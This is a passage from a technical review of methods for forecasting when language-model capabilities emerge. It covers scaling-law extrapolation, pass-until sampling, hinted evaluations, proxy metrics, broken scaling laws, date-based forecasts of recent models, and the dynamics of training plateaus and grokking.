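Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over three wrong options, giving each 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts the whole 0.6 on one of them. Even a perfect forecast of the 0.4 is therefore not enough to predict the score.

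The researchers measured the size of this effect in five model families. For each question in ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, they calculated how closely the score tracked training compute. When the score was the logarithm of the probability that a model gives the right answer out of everything it could write next, about 90 per cent of questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75. The share fell to 40 per cent when they counted only the probability on the listed options, which brought the wrong options into the calculation. Scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced the share further, and using the Brier score did not restore it.

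Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. Moving probability from one wrong option to another can make a wrong answer right or leave it wrong, depending on how close each option was to being chosen, so the shifts don't cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. They found that probability on the right and wrong options tends to rise together with compute, but for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

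This may help to explain Du's plateaus. As a model learns to reply with one of the listed options, the probability of all of them rises and its score stays at 25 per cent. If so, the probability of the right answer, out of everything the model could write, would rise during the plateau because the model was learning the format of the test, not the subject.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

The most direct remedy is to keep the all-or-nothing score but measure it much more finely. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called PassUntil. A model attempts a problem repeatedly until it has passed r times, where r is usually 1 or 2. If that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. A model with a true pass rate of p needs 1/p attempts on average for one pass, so a pass rate of 0.01% requires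 about 10,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues stopped at 100,000.

Researchers trained two series of models, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted a curve to the pass rates of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the pass rate of the largest. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the forecast was 5.987 per cent and the actual pass rate was 5.990 per cent.

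That was the best of four forecasts. In the other series, the HumanEval forecast was about 3 per cent too high relative to the result, and the forecast for Emoji Movie, in which the model names a film from a row of emoji, was 19 per cent too high. These figures come from fitting a separate curve to each problem, also using the loss on the hardest ones. Fitting one curve to the whole test gave a HumanEval forecast that was 9 per cent too high in the first series and 21 per cent too high in the second. The forecasts also reached only a short way ahead. Hu and colleagues trained each model on up to 20 tokens per parameter, so the 2.4-billion-parameter model took only about 2.6 times as much compute as the 1.5-billion one.

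PassUntil doesn't work well on tasks that a model can pass by guessing. On a four-option question, a model with no skill passes a quarter of the time, and the noise from lucky guesses hides any slight improvement.

A more worrying failure appeared on eight tasks that asked models to continue patterns unlike anything in ordinary text. On three of them, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts. On the other five, the pass rate was measurable at every model size, but its growth sped up relative to the fitted law. A forecaster with results from only the small models would have seen real progress but expected the skill to emerge later than it did.

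The p^n argument can't explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step of a task follows the law at its own rate, growth on the whole task slows down, because the hardest step increasingly limits it. They suggest instead that a network may contain several mechanisms for one task, and that a stronger mechanism overtakes a weaker one as models grow. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the data better, though they say this is only a superficial test.

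The method is too expensive for many of the skills that matter most for safety. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey et al., 2026) reports that one attempt by a frontier model at AISI's simulated company networks costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, a single success would cost several million dollars.

### Fine-tuning to bring the onset forward

Snell and colleagues tried to make a skill appear in models that are still too weak to show it. When they fine-tuned a model on examples of a task, its score rose above guessing at a higher pretraining loss, meaning earlier in training. Using more examples moved this point earlier still.

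To turn this into a forecast, they took checkpoints from one model with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of task data and found the onset for each amount. They then fitted the curve

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

Here E is the pretraining loss at the onset, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. Following the curve down to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt forecasts the onset for a model that hasn't been fine-tuned. The researchers checked these forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

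Using all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, they forecast the onset to within 0.1 units of loss on all four tests. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked. It stayed that accurate using models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model past the onset on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA (a test of grammatical judgement), and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. With less compute than that, the forecasts missed by more than 0.1.

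An error of 0.1 can mean a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a hard programming test on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored almost nothing. They predicted that the skill would emerge at a loss 0.15 units below that of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. They calculated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They had no model of that size to check the forecast against.

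Nobody knows why fine-tuning moves the onset. It may bring out an ability the model already has, or it may speed up a change that further pretraining would have produced. Snell and colleagues also doubt that fine-tuning would work as well for an agent that has to combine many skills, because a little fine-tuning often barely improves general ability.

### Giving the model part of the answer

Van Adrichem and colleagues predicted much further ahead. They made a test easier by a controlled amount, measured small models on the easier versions, and worked back from those results to the original test.

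The tester gives hints in three ways. In truncation, the model sees the first part of a worked solution. In masking, it sees the whole solution with some words hidden. In logit mixing, a stronger model helps choose each token, and the tester sets how much influence the stronger model has. In each case, setting the hint level H to zero gives the original test.

They tried this on Delphi, a series of open models built to one recipe with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 training operations. On GSM8K without hints, the models score close to zero until about 10^22 operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 operations upwards scored above 7 per cent. Accuracy rose smoothly both with more help and with more compute, and a given amount of help was worth a roughly constant multiple of compute. That allowed them to fit one curve to everything:

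accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β1·C + β2·H + β3))

C is the logarithm of compute and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. L and A are the curve's lower and upper limits, F is the floor for weak models, and the β constants set where the curve rises and how steeply. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

With logit mixing and only the models up to 10^20 operations, the curve predicted the 10^23 model's accuracy of 25.9 per cent to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models without hints was 13 points too low. Truncation and masking also did well across several model families and three tests, and hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, an ordinary scaling law fitted to only two small models predicted almost 100 per cent for a model that scored 12, while the forecast with hints was 3 points off.

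A thousandfold lead is far better than a fourfold one, but it depends on several conditions. Logit mixing needed a strong teacher that divides text into the same tokens as the models under test, and its forecasts were poor when the teacher came from the same family as those models. Truncation and masking need only worked solutions. On Delphi, however, at leads beyond tenfold, one method's forecasts were much too high and the other's much too low, and only their average did well.

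The forecast also relied on training each small model several times with different seeds. With only one run at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. A developer who trains one large model gets a single outcome, not an average. For some skills, different seeds produce two clusters of outcomes, even when the score is continuous.

The main results leave out families in which every model scored zero on the original test, because the right forecast is then trivially zero. But those families are needed to measure how often the method raises a false alarm. Van Adrichem and colleagues have not yet tried hints on safety tests or on long tasks for agents. For the agent tasks, they suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish.

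### Watching how a model reads a solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise a good step towards solving it. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) run an expert's written solution through a model and record how well it predicts each token. They combine ten measures, such as the rank of the expert's token among the model's guesses, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as counting rare words more heavily. This gives 80 proxy metrics from a single pass through the text, without the model having to produce an answer.

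Proxy metrics pick up differences between models that are far too small for their task scores to be useful. Patel and colleagues used these metrics on models with as few as 4 million parameters to compare 25 sets of training text. They correctly predicted which of two sets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model more than 85 per cent of the time. Reaching similar accuracy from the small models' test scores took about 10,000 times as much compute.

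They also made forecasts within a single training run, using checkpoints up to step 80,000 of a 7-billion-parameter model to predict its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The typical error averaged 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from pretraining loss and 5.5 for one from compute. However, the loss and compute forecasts were each more accurate than theirs on three of the ten tests.

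This experiment, which covers one model, shows that proxy metrics can forecast how high a score will go, but it doesn't show that they can predict when a skill will first appear. No single metric was best for every test, so a forecaster has to use early data to choose among 80, and a choice that works for one test may fail for another.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges* (2026), use other tasks as an early signal of how well a model will learn to use tools such as external software, which pretrained models can hardly do before fine-tuning. They looked for ordinary tests whose scores rose and fell with tool use across 34 published models and depended more on the training data than on the random seed. They then used a weighted total of those scores to rank six ways of training a model.

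Six training set-ups make 15 pairs. After 0.5 or 2.4 trillion of the 3.6 trillion training tokens, the method put 5 pairs in the wrong order for a small model and 3 for a larger one. At the end of pretraining, it got between 0 and 2 wrong. Three of the early errors for each model involved set-ups that differed only in how the developers would reduce the size of the weight updates near the end, and these set-ups had identical scores at the early checkpoints. Measuring a checkpoint can't reveal a change that the developer hasn't made yet, so the forecaster would also need the training recipe.

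The result is a ranking, which is not enough for safety. A developer could use it to predict which of six models will use tools best, but not whether or when any of them will pass a dangerous level.

### How much of the apparent limit is practical

The test from weather science asks how much further a forecast reaches each time the measurement improves by the same factor. Only PassUntil comes with a formula that allows the calculation. For one series of models, Hu and colleagues fitted the HumanEval pass rate as exp(−3.54·N^(−0.29)), with N in billions of parameters. Treating all the problems as equally hard, the formula gives the smallest model whose skill would show up at a given number of attempts per problem:

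| Attempts per problem | Smallest model with about one pass | Reduction in size from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 million parameters | |
| 1,000 | 100 million | 4.0 times |
| 10,000 | 37 million | 2.7 times |
| 100,000 | 17 million | 2.2 times |

Each tenfold increase in attempts gains less than the one before, but the combined reduction can grow indefinitely, so in principle enough attempts would reveal the skill in a model of any size. On tasks that follow this law, the limit is practical, and it is severe because the number of attempts needed rises much faster than the lead. These results come from a fitted curve rather than an experiment, and the last row is for a model smaller than any that Hu and colleagues trained.

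Delphi is a good example of how a practical limit can look intrinsic. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the ordinary scaling law to models up to 10^22 operations instead of 10^20, a hundredfold increase in compute, the error fell only from 13 points to 12. Someone who stopped there might well have concluded that nobody could forecast the skill. But hints brought the error below 3 points with the smaller models alone, so most of the apparent limit came from a score that didn't reflect what those models could do.

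On the tasks with accelerating growth, by contrast, every pass rate was measurable, and the forecast would have failed because the fitted law was wrong. More attempts would not help. Weather scientists call this model error, and a better theory of how skills develop might remove it.

Nobody has run the test for fine-tuning, hints or the two kinds of proxy, which would mean improving the measurement repeatedly by equal steps. The gains so far make it likely that much of the unpredictability reported in 2022 was practical, at least for school mathematics, exam questions and short programs. They are weaker evidence about the scatter between seeds, which hinted forecasts average out, or about changes that build up inside a network while every score stays flat.

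### Skills that nobody has thought to test

All these methods start from a named skill and a way to test it. PassUntil needs an automatic check that can mark thousands of attempts. Fine-tuning needs training examples. Hints and proxy metrics need worked solutions, so for a dangerous skill someone would have to write out how to do it. Zhang and Yan's method needs published models that already have the skill, so that the forecaster can see which other test results correlate with it. It can't be used for a skill that no model has yet shown.

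Van Adrichem and colleagues expect suitable tests to become scarcer as models improve, because it is getting harder to write problems that have clear, verified solutions and that the best models can't already solve.

A skill that no one has thought of has no test to score and no solution to give hints from. Forecasts of pretraining loss don't reveal it either, because they don't identify individual skills, and the skill's effect on the average loss may be too small to see.

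## How errors grow when scaling laws are extrapolated

Forecasting a large model means extending a curve beyond the last measurement, however precisely the forecaster has measured small models. Errors in the curve's constants cause larger errors in the forecast the further the curve extends, and forecasters can use the scaling law to calculate how fast those errors grow.

### From the exponent to the onset

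Let R be the part of the loss that compute can still remove, L − L_inf. Let C0 be a level of compute in the middle of the small runs, where the forecaster knows that R equals R0. The scaling law then becomes

R(C) = R0·(C/C0)^(−b)

An error of db in the exponent multiplies the forecast by (C/C0)^(−db). When db is small, this changes R by a fraction of about

db·ln(C/C0)

If b is 0.05, db is 0.002 and the large run uses 1,000 times as much compute as C0, the forecast of R is wrong by only 0.002 × ln(1000), or 1.4 per cent.

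The same error matters more if the forecaster wants to know when a skill will appear. Suppose that it appears once R falls to a threshold R*, as some skills did in the models that Du and colleagues trained. Solving for compute gives

C* = C0·(R0/R*)^(1/b)

With b at 0.05, the exponent 1/b is 20, so a small fractional error in R becomes an error 20 times as large in the natural logarithm of compute. The 1.4 per cent error becomes 0.28, and the forecast onset is wrong by a factor of e^0.28, or about 1.3. The threshold R* is also uncertain, and if it is wrong by 3 per cent, the onset is wrong by a factor of 1.8. If both errors shift the onset in the same direction, the factor is 2.4.

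The error in the logarithm of R grows by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. This is the steady drift in the first row of the earlier table on error growth, where the forecast horizon lengthens in proportion to precision. If the forecaster knows the threshold exactly and can accept an onset wrong by a factor of 2, the forecast here stays accurate enough for 7.5 orders of magnitude of compute. Halving db would extend that to 15, so the limit is purely practical as long as the power law holds.

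### Where the errors in the curve come from

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, work out how far an error in one small model's loss moves the forecast. If L_inf is known, the scaling law is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The forecast at a larger scale u* is then a weighted sum of the measured log losses, and the weight on model size j is

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)·(u_j − ū)/S

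K is the number of sizes, u_j is the logarithm of each size, ū is the average of those logarithms and S is the sum of their squared distances from ū. With four evenly spaced sizes and a forecast one step past the largest, the weights are −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1.

In these experiments, each model is twice the size of the one before and takes about four times the compute, so a model five steps past the largest would take about a thousand times the largest model's compute. At that distance the weight on the largest model is 2.2, so a 1 per cent error in its removable loss becomes a 2.2 per cent error in the forecast. With b at 0.05, the predicted onset is then wrong by a factor of about 1.6.

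The negative weight on the smallest model matters because small models are hard to train well. Lourie and colleagues tried many random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model's parameters. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A developer who tries only a few combinations will therefore tend to overstate the loss most for the smallest models. This makes the fitted line too steep and the forecast for the large model too optimistic.

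Researchers fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on a model of 268 million, which takes about 64 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. When they tried 4 or 16 hyperparameter combinations per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. Many reported failures of small-scale forecasts may therefore be due to inadequate tuning, which is a practical limit.

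L_inf is harder to pin down. Consider two curves that have the same loss and the same slope at C0:

| | Curve A | Curve B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_inf | 1.70 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| Loss at 10 times C0 | 2.591 | 2.590 | 0.001 |
| Loss at 1,000 times C0 | 2.408 | 2.400 | 0.008 |
| Loss at 1,000,000 times C0 | 2.201 | 2.175 | 0.026 |
| Compute at which loss reaches 2.2 | 1,050,000 times C0 | 420,000 times C0 | a factor of 2.5 |

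These curves would be hard to tell apart using only runs within ten times C0, yet their predictions of when a skill with a threshold of 2.2 will appear differ by a factor of 2.5. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to independent samples of small runs, the fitted curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of L_inf varied greatly.

This affected a real design choice between two places to put the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a workable range. The extrapolated curves showed the design that did worse in their tests eventually overtaking the other if each design had its own L_inf, but never if both shared one. They could not tell from the small runs which assumption was right.

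### From loss to accuracy

Forecasters often convert loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. For a skill that rises from 0 to 100 per cent, the simplest version is

accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(k·(L − L0)))

L0 is the loss at which accuracy reaches 50 per cent, and k sets how steeply accuracy rises. The curve is steepest at L0, where a small error e in the loss changes accuracy by about k·e/4.

Suppose that k is 40 and that R is about 0.7 at L0. The 1.4 per cent error from the earlier example is then an error of 0.01 in the loss. If the forecast loss is too low by that amount, the forecast accuracy is too high:

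| Actual loss | Actual accuracy | Forecast accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L0 + 0.20 | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| L0 + 0.05 | 12% | 17% |
| L0 | 50% | 60% |
| L0 − 0.10 | 98.2% | 98.8% |

A curve this steep is not extreme, since with b at 0.05 accuracy still needs about a 20-fold increase in compute to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. The error in predicted accuracy also shrinks again as the model nears its ceiling on the task, whereas a weather forecast does not become useful again once errors have overwhelmed it. An accurate forecast of a model's final accuracy may therefore be weak evidence that the forecaster knew when the capability would emerge.

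In practice the forecaster has to estimate k and L0 as well, often from models on the flat part of the curve. Well before the onset, accuracy is approximately

m·exp(−k·(L − L0))

where m is the ceiling, which was 100 per cent above. Only the product m·exp(k·L0) affects this expression, so early scores can't separate the ceiling from the midpoint. With k at 40, a skill that will level off at 20 per cent looks the same at this stage as one that will reach 100 per cent but has a midpoint 0.04 lower. The finer measurements described earlier would reveal progress in both cases without showing which skill will become reliable.

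### How well forecasts of skills have worked

These calculations assume that accuracy follows a smooth curve as loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tested this assumption on 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39 per cent), scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

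The results also depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, models trained on two collections of web text followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages. When they measured it on code, one collection appeared much better. On a question-answering test, changing the text reversed which collection seemed to improve scores faster.

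The 39 per cent figure describes the shapes of curves, and the paper did not measure how wrong a forecast for each task would have been. The design of the experiments also caused some of the irregularity. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range, but a trend appeared in a group with a wider range. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to "current practice" and think better techniques may overcome the difficulty.

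Forecasters can reduce the noise by combining scores from many tests. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did this in their 2024 work on observational scaling laws, using published scores instead of new training runs. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single combined score explained about 80 per cent of the variation between models across those tests. A forecaster can predict this combined score first, then convert it into a score on a particular task. But the method needs results from several models in a new family before it can forecast the rest, so it helps least when a developer changes its training recipe.

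*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network trained on 144 public training runs. For a new run, the network uses accuracies from the first 20 per cent of training, along with the probabilities the model being trained gives to individual words, to forecast accuracy over the remaining 80 per cent. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to each task. The curves had an advantage because they were given the actual future loss, so all their error came from converting loss into accuracy.

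The fixed formulas' error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new seeds of familiar ones. The neural network was more accurate than the formulas on unfamiliar families too. Hu, Pan and colleagues conclude that existing scaling laws are weak because their formulas are restrictive, not because of anything fundamental to the problem.

Their evidence supports this for tasks that improve gradually. However, many scores in the experiment changed little. Always guessing a task's average accuracy from other runs gave typical errors of only 2 to 9 points on the ten main tests. The forecasts also reached at most five times as far into training as the data, and they used measurements from the run itself, which a developer doesn't have when deciding whether to start a run.

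In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) forecast the best result that developers are likely to get from a given amount of pretraining compute after all later training. They collected scores for thousands of models on six tests and, for each test, fitted an S-shaped boundary that 98 per cent of models at any level of compute should fall below. At 10^24 operations, for example, the boundary for a set of hard mathematics problems was a score of 54 per cent.

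They then checked boundaries from one period against models released in the next, usually three months later. On four tests the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 points of 98 per cent. On mathematics the boundary kept rising, because developers were getting more out of the same compute. The average error across all six tests was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat boundary that ignored compute, so taking compute into account improved the predictions only modestly. The researchers compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so their results show how long a boundary stays valid but not whether it extends to larger runs.

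### Breaks in the curve

Extrapolation fails more seriously if the curve changes direction beyond the data. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one join, or break, it is

y = A + B·x^(−c0)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c1·f)

Here y is the model's error on a task and x is the quantity that grows, such as compute or the amount of data. A is the lowest error that scaling can reach, and B sets the starting level. On logarithmic axes, the error above A falls with slope c0 before the break at x = d and with slope c0 + c1 after it. A small f makes the change in slope sharp.

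Caballero and colleagues compared this formula with four simpler ones. It gave the best extrapolation on 69 per cent of image tasks and 75 per cent of language tasks, while no other formula was best on more than 14 per cent of either. But in tests by Hu, Pan and colleagues, the broken law had larger errors than an S-shaped curve on several tasks, despite its flexibility.

To find out how early a break becomes predictable, Caballero and colleagues trained very small models to add four-digit numbers. They varied the number of training examples and averaged more than 1,000 seeds at each point. The break came at about 415 examples, but they could extrapolate the curve accurately only when their data included runs with at least 720 examples. They then generated points from the fitted formula with no noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many seeds. Even then, they needed points up to at least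 415 examples.

The formula shows why. Well before the break, its effect on the logarithm of the error above A is about

c1·f·(x/d)^(1/f)

If c1 is 2 and f is 0.1, the effect of the break is 0.02 per cent at half the scale where the break occurs, and about a thousand times smaller at a quarter of that scale. Random noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting the break at a quarter of its scale would take about a million times as many runs as detecting it at half.

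If the forecaster can detect an effect no smaller than e, the earliest warning comes at the scale x given by

ln(d/x) = f·ln(c1·f/e)

This has the same form as the forecast horizon under exponential error growth, with 1/f in place of the growth rate g. When f is 0.1, each halving of the measurement error brings the warning forward by only 7 per cent in scale. As f approaches zero, the warning disappears, however precise the measurements are. This result comes from applying the formula, not from an experiment, and it is optimistic because detecting a break is easier than working out how steep the curve will be after it.

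The noise-free simulation fits this account. In exact arithmetic, someone who knew the formula could work out the whole curve from any stretch of it. The failure to predict the curve past the break before 415 examples, even with near-perfect knowledge, must therefore come from rounding and the fitting procedure.

A sufficiently sharp break is thus close to intrinsically unpredictable from the scores of smaller runs alone. But testing the Delphi models with hints revealed progress that was not visible in their ordinary scores. A limit can therefore be intrinsic to one way of scoring small models but only practical for someone who can test them differently.

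Measurements of the current curve cannot rule out a later break. Caballero and colleagues say there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data. Forecasts should allow for that possibility, but most methods produce a single best curve without an uncertainty range, according to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025).

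### Forecasts by date

A scaling law predicts what a given amount of compute will produce. To predict what AI will be able to do by a certain date, forecasters also have to guess how much compute developers will buy, what they will invent and which models they will release. For example, the acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss in early 2026 would have made a date-based forecast inaccurate.

A forecast that misjudges the compute at which a capability emerges also misjudges the date. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that pace, a forecast that is off by a factor of 1.3 in compute is about three and a half months early or late, and one that is off by a factor of 1.8 is nearly eight months early or late. Better algorithms would shrink both errors in time.

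Release dates can be more useful than compute for forecasting a model's test scores. Pimpale and colleagues tested six forecasting methods on 38 models, each time fitting earlier releases and forecasting the best of the later ones. The most accurate method predicted a general score from the release date and then converted it into a test score, with a typical error of 8.2 points, compared with 10.5 when it started from compute. Release dates reflect better algorithms as well as larger budgets, and companies publish them but often keep compute secret. The advantage is not certain, because few models set records and some test periods lasted only two months. When the researchers predicted test scores directly, without the general score, compute did slightly better than dates.

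In February 2025 they used a similar method to forecast the performance of agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. They predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and that agents with only simple supporting software would solve 54 per cent. According to *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6 per cent in April 2026, so agents reached the predicted level within about three months of the predicted date.

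This is a good result for a forecast made about a year ahead, but the test is lenient because the score is near the ceiling. The same forecast predicted a score of 90 per cent around March 2026, so a two-month error in timing would change the predicted score by only about 3 points. The researchers were much less certain about research engineering. They expected agents to match human experts on a set of machine-learning tasks around December 2026, with a 95 per cent range from August 2025 to May 2033.

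Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is an example of a single model departing from a trend. In the model's system card, Anthropic (2026) described "a striking leap in scores" over its previous best model. Anthropic tracks progress with an index that combines many tests. A line through eight of its leading models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, equal to roughly five months of progress at that rate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests and puts the model around seven months ahead of trend.

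*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that a faster trend began with Mythos Preview. One way to check is to split the trend at an earlier model and compare the slopes before and after. *Overview*, an unofficial summary of the system card, reports that the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic made the split. The wide range is unsurprising because the last point has the most influence on a fitted line. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the same unofficial guide, explains that Mythos Preview's score was also less certain than usual because most of the tests in the index were too easy for it.

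Nine days later Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which was only 1.0 point above the old line. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, takes this as evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead because it was a larger model. According to the unofficial summary, Anthropic instead credits advances by its human researchers. If Mowshowitz is right, a forecaster who knew Mythos Preview's size might have been much less surprised than one who knew only the date. One later model is not enough to decide between these explanations, especially one that was less capable than Mythos Preview and so did not extend the frontier.

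Human forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94 per cent by September. If scores on that test follow an S-shaped curve over time, 32 and 94 per cent lie on either side of its steepest part, so the error in timing may have been smaller than the 62-point gap suggests.

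Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Part of the difference may come from what each group knew, since company leaders know what their own firms plan to build. But they also have reasons to be optimistic, and optimism alone would have improved their scores in a period of unusually fast progress.

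## Why learning stalls and then jumps within a single run

Within a single run, a score can also stay flat for most of training and then rise sharply between two checkpoints. A simple equation reproduces this shape. Suppose a skill depends on one internal feature, and let m measure how closely the network's weights match that feature, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. Random weights match any given feature slightly by chance, so m starts at a tiny value m0.

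How fast training raises m depends on how much a larger m would lower the loss. Many features help only in combination with other parts of the network. At first those parts are weak too, so a slightly larger m makes little difference to the loss and m hardly moves. As the parts strengthen, each makes the others more useful, and m grows faster. The score changes only when m nears some level m*, and by then m is rising fast.

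In the mildest case, m grows in proportion to itself:

dm/dt = g·m

Here t counts training steps. The solution is m = m0·exp(g·t), so the onset comes at step

T = (1/g)·ln(m*/m0)

With g = 0.01, m* = 0.5 and m0 = 0.001, the onset is at about step 621. Doubling m0 to 0.002 moves it to about step 552, about 69 steps earlier (ln(2)/0.01). The same formula gives the forecast horizon under exponential error growth, except that here a useful feature grows instead of an error.

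If the feature pays off only when two other parts are in place, and all three grow together, the growth rate depends on the square of m:

dm/dt = c·m²

Integrating from m0 to m* gives

T = (1/c)·(1/m0 − 1/m*) ≈ 1/(c·m0)

When growth is proportional to m², doubling m0 halves the wait. With c = 1 and the same values as before, the onset moves from step 998 to step 498. The plateau is also much flatter than when growth is proportional to m. Before m0 is doubled, m doesn't pass 0.05 until step 980 of 998, compared with step 391 of 621 when growth is proportional to m.

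A finer score can't remove this kind of plateau. *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares emergence to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher until they clear a one-metre hurdle. Measuring the height of each jump would show the athlete's progress, but under these equations the height itself barely changes for most of training and then rises sharply.

### Where the equations come from

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) derives growth laws like these for a network that has to find one unknown direction in a space of N dimensions. The network trains on a stream of random examples, using each one once. The overlap between the network's guess and the true direction is m, which for a random guess is about 1/√N, or 0.018 when N is 3,000. While m is small, its average change per step is proportional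 to m^(k−1). The number k, which the paper calls the information exponent, depends on the shape of the average loss near m = 0.

When k is 1, the push doesn't depend on m and there is no plateau. The network needs roughly N examples to reach a noticeable overlap, compared with about N·ln N when k is 2 and about N² when k is 3, apart from logarithmic factors. Whenever k is at least 2, this initial search uses nearly all the data, and the rest of the learning is quick. A small change in the task can greatly lengthen the search. If x is the input's component along the unknown direction, k is 1 when the correct output is x³ but 3 when it is x³ − 3x.

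*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied a task with an especially clear plateau. Each input is a string of n random bits, and the right answer depends on whether k particular bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. If k is 3, knowing two of the bits doesn't help, because both answers are still equally likely until the third is known. Almost all the network designs tested made no visible progress for a long time and then improved rapidly.

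They worked out the growth exactly for one idealised network. The weight on each relevant bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the weights on the others, so with three relevant bits and equal weights m, dm/dt = m². They proved that as n grows, this network spends nearly all its time before success with an error of at least 49 per cent, when guessing gives 50. In ordinary networks, they found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose gradually throughout the plateau.

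They also ruled out that the networks were searching at random until they succeeded. A random search is most likely to succeed on its first try, but in a million runs none finished much sooner than the median. Runs with the same starting weights but different batches took similar amounts of time, while runs with different starting weights took very different amounts. On this task, the starting weights largely determine when the jump comes, so a forecaster who could measure m0 precisely would know roughly when to expect it.

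*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives chance a larger role. In its account, the network is stuck in a poor solution where every small change raises the loss, until random differences between batches push it over the barrier. The logarithm of the typical wait is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. Such an escape resembles radioactive decay, in that a checkpoint from the plateau might reveal the odds of escape at each step but would show no sign that it was near. The evidence comes from a minimal model that the researchers deliberately trapped, and the results on parities fit this account badly.

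### Grokking and induction heads

Grokking is the best-studied delayed jump. Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small networks learning modular arithmetic quickly memorise their training examples, do little better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then get almost all of them right. The training loss is already low during this plateau, unlike in the parity task, where the loss stays high.

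In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network adds numbers. It turns each number into a rotation around a circle and combines the rotations. They used this finding to define progress measures, which are quantities calculated from the network's internals that change gradually as the mechanism forms. The network first memorises answers, then builds the general method while its test score stays flat, and finally removes the memorised answers. The researchers needed a fully trained network to analyse before they could define these measures.

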